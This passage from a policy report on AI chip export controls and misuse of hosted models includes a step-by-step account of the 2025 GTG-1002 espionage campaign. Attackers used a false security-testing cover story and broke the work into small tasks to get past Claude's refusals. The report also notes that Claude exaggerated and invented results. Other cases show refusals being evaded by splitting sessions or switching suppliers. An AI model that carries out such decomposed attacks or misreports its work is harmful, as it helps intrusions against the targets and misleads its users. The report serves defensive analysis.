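China can also retaliate with exports of its own. Rare earths are 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and China refines most of the world's supply. Estimates of its share range from about 70% in Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) to more than 90% in Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China's main measures since late 2024 are:

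| Introduced | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | A ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, with stricter reviews for graphite | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | In force |
| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology, some battery materials, and foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

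The December 2024 ban followed an expansion of American chip controls, and many observers saw it as retaliation. The April 2025 licences came after President Trump's tariffs. In October Beijing copied an American method when it claimed control over foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths. The claim works much like the foreign direct product rule.

Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in South Korea in late October 2025. China paused the October measures and the December 2024 ban, and Washington held back an extra 100% tariff. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reported the first two-month extension, on 9 November 2026. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported the second, on 24 November. Exporters still need licences for the minerals in the 2024 ban, and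 China still forbids sales to American military users.

The evidence that this pressure weakened the chip controls is circumstantial. In November 2025, as China paused its measures, BIS suspended its rule on affiliates of Entity List companies. Trump approved H200 sales the following month, after trade talks with China. Despite the truce, BIS restricted rented computing on 19 November 2026, and Beijing still extended its pause five days later. China's foreign ministry called American export controls "economic coercion", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*, but made no specific threat.

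China's leverage is also temporary. American officials are urging other countries to find new mineral suppliers, and each time China cuts off supplies, companies have another reason to build refineries elsewhere.

### Customers that are not rivals

Gulf and European buyers have a limited chance of replacing American chips, despite the size of China's market. Xu said Huawei could not meet demand even at home, supplied only a few foreign customers and had no plans to expand abroad for now. A country that Nvidia refuses to supply could turn to AMD or Google, but both are also American companies.

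This helps explain why some governments accept conditions. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, even the approved companies are already subject to the limit on renting computing power to Chinese customers.

The disclosure rules Malaysia has announced for its data centres may help Malaysian buyers get licences from BIS, and they cost the country less than turning away Chinese tenants would.

Belfield has proposed a broader bargain, a Secure Chips Agreement under which only countries that met an international agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Members would keep a register of chips and accept random audits. Buyers might prefer published rules to case-by-case decisions in Washington, but the United States would have to give up some of its freedom to refuse buyers.

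The European Union will find it easier to reduce its dependence on foreign software than on foreign hardware. A European cloud company could run an open-weight model on its own servers, which would protect its customers from a sudden cut-off by an American developer or cloud provider. Switching to this arrangement could take a single company months. The cloud company would still need American chips, although the ones it already owned would keep working, and a European replacement for Nvidia would take many years to develop.

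The Trump administration wants to keep these customers by selling them American chips, cloud services and models together, through its programme to export the "full AI technology stack". A customer that buys all three from the United States would have more to replace if it left, but it would also lose more if Washington cut it off.

### Whether controls speed up Chinese industry

Jensen Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China strengthens Huawei. American Affairs (2026) makes a broader argument that controls pushed the whole Chinese chip industry to advance faster. It calls local production of chip-making equipment Beijing's top industrial priority. The timing gives the broader argument some support, because after Washington banned Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025, Chinese officials stepped up pressure to buy Chinese chips, and Huawei's shipments then rose sharply.

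The argument is strongest for software. Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to write programs for Huawei's, and they find faults that Huawei can then fix. Epoch AI thinks this could improve Huawei's products faster than their specifications suggest, although Huawei's software is still years behind Nvidia's.

The argument is weaker for factories. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so extra demand does little to raise its output this year. It is short of manufacturing capacity and memory, which the equipment and HBM controls are meant to restrict. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) says the equipment controls have held SMIC at 7-nanometre technology. It calculated that even 4 million Huawei chips in 2027 would provide only about 2% of Nvidia's computing power. Washington could therefore allow more chip sales to China and still keep the equipment controls.

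Demand matters more over several years because it pays for new factories. ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, a Chinese memory maker. Without export controls, some of that money might have gone to Nvidia and its Korean memory suppliers.

But China also develops substitutes for machines it can still import. American controls do not cover most of the equipment for hybrid bonding, which joins stacked pieces of silicon. Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, made about 27% of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. The Chinese company Naura still introduced its own bonding machine in March 2026. Fear of future controls may have encouraged Naura, but the launch suggests that actual bans are not the only reason China seeks self-sufficiency.

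How much revenue for research Nvidia would lose, which is Huang's concern, also depends on supply. Memory is so scarce that Nvidia is reducing the amount in its next flagship chip. While the shortage lasts, Nvidia can probably sell elsewhere much of what it cannot sell in China, so it is likely to lose much less revenue for research than Huang's $50 billion figure for the Chinese market implies. The loss would be more serious if supply caught up with demand.

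Better data could settle some of this:

- Dated investment plans from SMIC and CXMT would show whether spending jumped after each new control or continued an earlier trend.
- SMIC's yields and output per machine would show whether equipment controls are working. If they are, its production of usable chips should grow more slowly than its spending.
- Huawei's unfilled orders during a period of free Nvidia imports would show how many customers it owes to the controls. Beijing's own limits currently make that test impossible.

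Huawei's output in 2027 should be better evidence than this year's of whether controls on equipment and memory work, because the stockpile of foreign memory will probably be gone. If output falls towards the level that CXMT's memory supply allows, that would support the case for the controls. If output keeps rising quickly, researchers will have to take the chips apart to see whether the memory is Chinese or smuggled.

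## What the controls have done to misuse

Even if Huawei makes fewer chips in 2027, that won't show that Chinese models are worse than they would otherwise have been, let alone that anyone has done less harm with AI. Fewer chips, a weaker rival and less misuse are separate results that each need their own evidence, though both sides of the debate often treat them as one.

The evidence on the controls' effects is strongest for chip supply, weaker for model capability and weakest for misuse. Trade records and company accounts give a fair idea of how many AI chips China has. Tests show that Chinese models trail the best American ones, but not why. The main evidence on misuse is what AI developers report about their own customers, and very little of it concerns chips.

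### China's share of computing power

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that 75% of the computing power in its data was in the United States and 15% was in China. Epoch AI later used customs records and Chinese production figures to work out where AI chips had gone since 2022. It estimated that 72% of their computing power was in the United States and about 10% was in China.

Such figures probably understate what Chinese developers can use. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese systems as a lower bound, because researchers can verify only some of the systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate implies that these make up a third of China's total, in which case the true total would be 50% higher than a count without them. Epoch AI still thinks smuggling is unlikely to close a gap of millions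 of chips. Its ownership data also do not track who uses a chip, so they leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

A country's total AI computing power is a poor guide to how much goes into any one training run. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI, so a Chinese developer or the Chinese military could partly make up for a small national total by using a larger share of it on one model.

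China's share also does not show how much the controls reduced it. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, so they might have bought fewer chips even without the controls. A lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, because ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were ready to spend over $35 billion on Nvidia's weaker cards. A chip shortage may also be part of the reason the revenue is low.

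The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. That is a strong argument that chip controls can limit supply. But Washington approved hundreds of thousands of H200-class chips and Beijing kept most of them out, so China itself caused part of its 2026 shortfall.

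### Turning a compute gap into a delay

A simple model converts a gap in computing power into time. Suppose the leader's compute grows *g*-fold each year and a buyer always has 1/*r* as much. The buyer has the amount that the leader had *d* years ago, when the leader's total was smaller by a factor of *g*ᵈ. So *g*ᵈ = *r*, and the delay is:

*d* = ln(*r*) / ln(*g*)

The 75% and 15% shares give *r* = 5, so with *g* = 5 the delay is one year. The 72% and 10% shares give *r* = 7.2. The right value of *g* is less clear, because researchers measure growth in different ways. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* tracks the world's total AI computing capacity, while Epoch AI tracks the computing power of chips sold each quarter.

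| What is growing | *g* | Delay if *r* = 5 | Delay if *r* = 7.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative figure | 5 | 1.0 years | 1.2 years |
| Compute used to train notable models, since 2010 (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*) | 4.1 | 1.1 years | 1.4 years |
| World AI computing capacity, since 2022 (Stanford HAI) | 3.3 | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter, since 2024 (Epoch AI) | 2.5 | 1.8 years | 2.2 years |

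Slower growth lengthens the delay, because the leader passed the buyer's present level longer ago. Tightening the controls brings diminishing returns, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the gap. With *g* = 5, doubling the gap from 5 to 10 adds only about five months to the delay.

The model also gives a rough estimate of how much loosening the controls would shorten the delay. China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, if Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is right. Adding the 879,000 chips that BIS approved by May 2026 would have increased that by about 44% and shortened the delay by three to five months, depending on *g*. Adding three million H200s would have shortened it by seven months to a year. Both estimates are high because they assume the chips arrive all at once and nobody else's supply grows in the meantime.

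Better algorithms shrink the delay. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights because its developers prepared the training data more carefully. If such improvements cut the compute needed for any given ability to a third each year, and the buyer learns of them at once, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the delay falls from one year to ln(5)/ln(15), or about seven months. If the buyer learns of each improvement six months late, the delay is nearly ten months, so keeping methods secret lengthens the delay, as chip controls do.

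For misuse, how soon a buyer can reach a fixed level of dangerous ability may matter more than how far the buyer is behind the leader. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a buyer with a fifth of the compute that a dangerous ability requires today would reach it in ln(5)/ln(3) years, or about a year and a half, without any new chips.

Copying a stronger model through distillation shortens the delay further. If it helps as much as doubling the buyer's compute, the gap falls from 5 to 2.5 and the delay to about seven months. Some delay remains because copying cannot take the buyer past the copied model, and the buyer must wait for that model's release and then collect its answers. Stealing the weights would remove most of this remaining delay, whatever the value of *r*.

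### Why the lag is not proof

The measured lag of open-weight models, most of them Chinese, is roughly four to seven months, well below the one to two years in the table. The difference could come from better algorithms, copying, developers concentrating their chips on a few models, or benchmarks that overstate open models' abilities. Several combinations of these would produce the same number, so a lag of seven months does not confirm any of them.

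It is even harder to say how much of the lag the controls caused. Chinese developers might trail because they have less revenue, or because Beijing restricts imports of Nvidia chips. Most countries that can buy those chips freely have no frontier developer either. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how far China would lag without the controls, which nobody can observe.

Chinese developers' own statements are weak evidence of a chip shortage. In January 2026, eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that Chinese technology leaders were tempering expectations in the AI race, and Huawei's Eric Xu has said the company cannot meet demand at home. Both are consistent with a real shortage, but executives may complain of one to get import permits from Beijing or to excuse a weak product, and may claim to manage with Chinese chips to please officials.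 Prices are better evidence. The price of an H200 server in mainland China tripled in a year, which is hard to explain without a shortage, though it is impossible to tell from prices whether Washington or Beijing caused it.

British and American officials' cyber tests of Chinese models don't depend on what companies say about themselves, and are the most reliable measurements of the gap in dangerous abilities. But they show only what a model can do in a test, not why its developer is behind or whether anyone is misusing it. Officials can also test only the models they can obtain, which probably excludes any that the Chinese military trained for itself.

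### Which control bears on which misuse

Even a long delay at the frontier would do little to prevent misuse that does not need a frontier model. The table rates how much each kind of control could limit misuse if suppliers enforced it properly. The ratings are judgements based on how each control works, not measurements.

| Misuse | Chip controls | Cloud controls | Model controls |
|---|---|---|---|
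| Training a frontier military model (state) | Strong: training takes tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to buy unnoticed | Moderate: so large a job stands out, but intermediaries can hide the customer | Moderate: developers can protect weights and block copying, but an army can start from an open-weight model |
| Mass surveillance (state) | Moderate: running a model over everyone's messages takes many chips, but collecting the messages does not | Strong if the data is on a vendor's servers, because the vendor can close the account; none if the state uses its own | Weak: the developer can stop helping to build the system, but the finished system can run on a local model |
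| Large cyber campaigns (state or criminal) | Weak: attackers can use a hosted model that runs on the developer's chips | Weak: the attackers' rented servers can stay far below the 12 million TPP limit | Strong for hosted models, because a long campaign leaves a pattern; weak for open-weight ones |
| Small-scale cyber or biological misuse (mostly non-state) | Almost none: 16 H100s can run a very large open-weight model, and smaller models need fewer | Almost none: the job is small and looks ordinary | Moderate: the developer can block requests, until an open-weight model can do the same work |

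Chip controls matter most for the training in the first row, but military AI often doesn't involve any. A user whom Anthropic linked to Chinese military research institutions had Claude write roughly 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. The user later changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The project needed a good programming assistant, and Anthropic provided one from its own servers until it banned the accounts.

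Chip controls may still help indirectly. A Chinese military researcher has a reason to use Claude only while it is better than the models available at home. If a chip shortage is partly why those models lag, it pushes foreign users towards hosted models, where the developer can see what they do. This is plausible, but it depends on the same unproven link between the controls and the lag.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

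In the best-documented case of a developer stopping state misuse, Anthropic detected an espionage operation in mid-September 2025 that used its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group tried to break into roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

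The attack worked as follows:

1. The operators chose a target and told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity company and were testing its defences.
2. Their software split the attack into small technical tasks, each of which looked legitimate by itself, and gave them to several copies of Claude.
3. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. A person reviewed the findings and approved the break-in.
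4. Claude collected passwords, tested where they worked and moved deeper into the network.
5. Claude sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service, and a person approved what to take.
6. Claude kept written records, so that other operators could take over.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the person supervising it spent two to ten minutes. The group wrote little malware of its own and relied mostly on standard open-source testing tools.

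The false story and the small tasks got past Claude's training to refuse such work. Anthropic says it detected the group because the activity went on for so long. Over the next ten days the company traced the operation, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Only the supplier of a hosted model could have done this, because nobody else could see all the requests together. Chip controls were irrelevant, since the group was using chips in somebody else's data centre. Anthropic's refusal to sell Claude in China had not kept the group out either.

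The bans stopped the group from using those accounts, but the bans could not recover stolen data. Anthropic also found signs that the group had handed its access to some networks to other teams, which would not need Claude to keep that access. Anthropic can see only how its own model is used, so it could not tell whether the group carried on with another one.

Some of the campaign's failures were unrelated to any control. Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery. Anthropic does not separate the effect of these errors from the effects of its bans and the targets' own defences, so the small number of successful intrusions does not show how much the bans prevented.

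Other security experts were sceptical. Anthropic did not name the targets or publish its evidence for blaming the Chinese state. It also published no technical indicators, such as internet addresses, that others could use to look for the same intruders, an omission that the researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does.

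The basic story is credible, partly because it was embarrassing for Anthropic to admit that a foreign state had used its product. The 80% to 90% figure has much weaker support. Anthropic based it on the speed, number and pattern of requests in logs that outsiders cannot see, and did not define what counts as a unit of tactical work. The company also sells AI to defenders and ended its report by urging them to use it.

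### What bans stopped and what carried on

Banning GTG-1002 did not stop others from using its method. By September 2026, Anthropic was finding the method among every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to lone criminals, and anyone could download software that did much the same. Anthropic banned 832 accounts between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse.

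The September report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes misuse of several other kinds and includes technical indicators for many cases. In some of them, Anthropic could see what its action had failed to stop:

| Case | What Anthropic restricted | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher outside the United States working on dangerous bird flu viruses | Help from its stronger models | Mostly clerical help from two weaker models |
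| A platform that gave life-science researchers hidden access to Claude | Accounts and relay networks | The operator was back within days |
| A surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | Further programming work | The finished system, which uses local models |
| A group in northern Yemen developing guided rockets | Further work on guidance software | A simulation toolkit that works offline |

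The bird flu case is the best evidence in the report that a control limited the harm a user could do. Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked the work on newer models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which cannot do expert-level biology. But Anthropic could not tell whether the researcher was also getting help from another company's model.

That possibility is realistic, because the hidden-access platform was built to provide such help. Its developer used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, so a refusal by one supplier may move the misuse to another. One of the platform's users had asked for help with a grant application for experiments that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests, but the research continued.

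The Mali case shows that a ban can do little once a system is finished. According to Anthropic, a consultant used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Officers can use it to produce a file on any phone number without having to provide a court order. The intelligence service still has the platform, although the consultant has lost access to Claude.

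Refusals also depend on how openly a user asks. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was writing surveillance malware, but its safeguards worked less well when he later split the job into smaller sessions. The Yemeni group also split up its work this way. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

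Threat reports like this one show that misuse happens and that developers can interrupt it, but they cannot show whether the total is rising or falling. Anthropic chose its most notable cases for its report, and a higher number of bans could mean more misuse or better detection. Nobody can count the people whom the safeguards deterred, who moved to another model, or who never used a hosted model. None of the cases above involved a user stopped by a shortage of chips, so they offer no direct evidence that chip controls reduce misuse.

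### The cost to lawful users

Suppliers rarely know a user's intentions, so safeguards that stop some misuse also hinder legitimate work. In another of Anthropic's biology cases, a researcher used Claude to catalogue animal venoms and design new painkillers. The same catalogue could help someone design a paralysing toxin. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can allow the benefits of such work while preventing the harm, and that it can safely offer its most advanced biology abilities only to vetted users. An independent scientist or a small laboratory in a poor country might fail vetting that a university with a compliance office would probably pass.

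Location checks can hurt the people the controls are meant to protect. Anthropic can require identification from users who seem to be in unsupported countries such as China, Russia and Iran, and it bans those who fail to provide it. An Iranian dissident has a better claim to use the product than an Iranian intelligence officer does, but has the same reason to avoid the check.

Cut-offs can also be sudden and badly explained, as Fable 5's users found in June 2026. A count of banned accounts, such as the 832 above, does not show how many the supplier banned by mistake.

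### Who restrains the suppliers

The deeper objection is that these controls put power in the hands of a few companies and one government without limiting how they use it. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power. Export rules can keep chips from a foreign army, but they do not stop the U.S. military from using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. When Anthropic tried to limit such uses by contract, the Pentagon demanded that it drop the limits.

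The US government has also loosened requirements for its own developers while tightening them for foreign customers. A 2023 executive order required companies to report the training of very large models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, as Ansari recounts.

Suppliers can learn a lot about foreign users, including people who never chose to deal with them. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to study one person's behaviour. An engineer at a large state-owned company revealed working passwords. DeepSeek and Xiaomi also fed their users' conversations to Claude. Some of the material from these companies contained the names, email addresses and business data of hundreds of ordinary users, in at least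 a dozen languages.

Anthropic thinks providers will see things that even governments cannot, and it shares some of its findings with the authorities. This is useful when a user is tracking a dissident, but it also exposes foreign companies with lawful business to the surveillance power that Farrell and Newman called the panopticon effect.

American courts have split over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and foreigners cannot vote in American elections. This weakens the reply that export controls were never meant to govern the United States because it has courts and elections for that purpose.

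A second reply is that concentrated American power is the lesser danger. This is a coherent position for someone who thinks the Chinese government is much more likely than the American one to misuse frontier AI, but it will not reassure a government that fears both.

Defenders can also point to competition, since customers who distrust one supplier can go to another. But a supplier's refusal prevents misuse only if the customer has no other supplier, which also leaves the customer little protection if the refusal is unfair. Whether concentration is mainly a strength or a danger therefore depends on how much one trusts the people making the decisions.

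Belfield proposes rules that would bind suppliers as well as buyers. Companies could accumulate large numbers of the latest chips only if they told their government about frontier training in advance, disclosed their security measures, reported how they used their data centres and shared their safety tests. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, an international agency would check that countries enforced these rules. To protect privacy, auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer would suggest that the chip was doing undeclared work, without revealing what the work was.

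These rules would make access depend less on the discretion of a company or an official, and American developers would have to follow them too. They would be weakest against a powerful government's own projects. For example, a ban on chip imports would be a poor way to discipline the United States, because it makes or controls much of what the agency would threaten to withhold.

Simpler safeguards could make cut-offs fairer sooner. A supplier or government could publish its grounds for ending access, give the customer its reasons and let the customer appeal to someone who did not make the decision. In an emergency, it could suspend access first and review the decision within days. Microsoft came close to holding a hearing when it let the Israeli defence ministry argue that it had kept to the terms, but Microsoft also decided the case.

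Published criteria help evaders. A customer who knows the 12 million TPP limit, for example, can split its work to stay below it. Suppliers could reduce this problem by publishing what they forbid and keeping their detection methods secret, as long as an independent reviewer could examine both.

An appeal to the supplier would be useless if its government had ordered the cut-off. The customer would then need a court in the supplier's country that was willing to hear a foreigner's case and able to see the government's evidence, which may be classified if the case involves national security.
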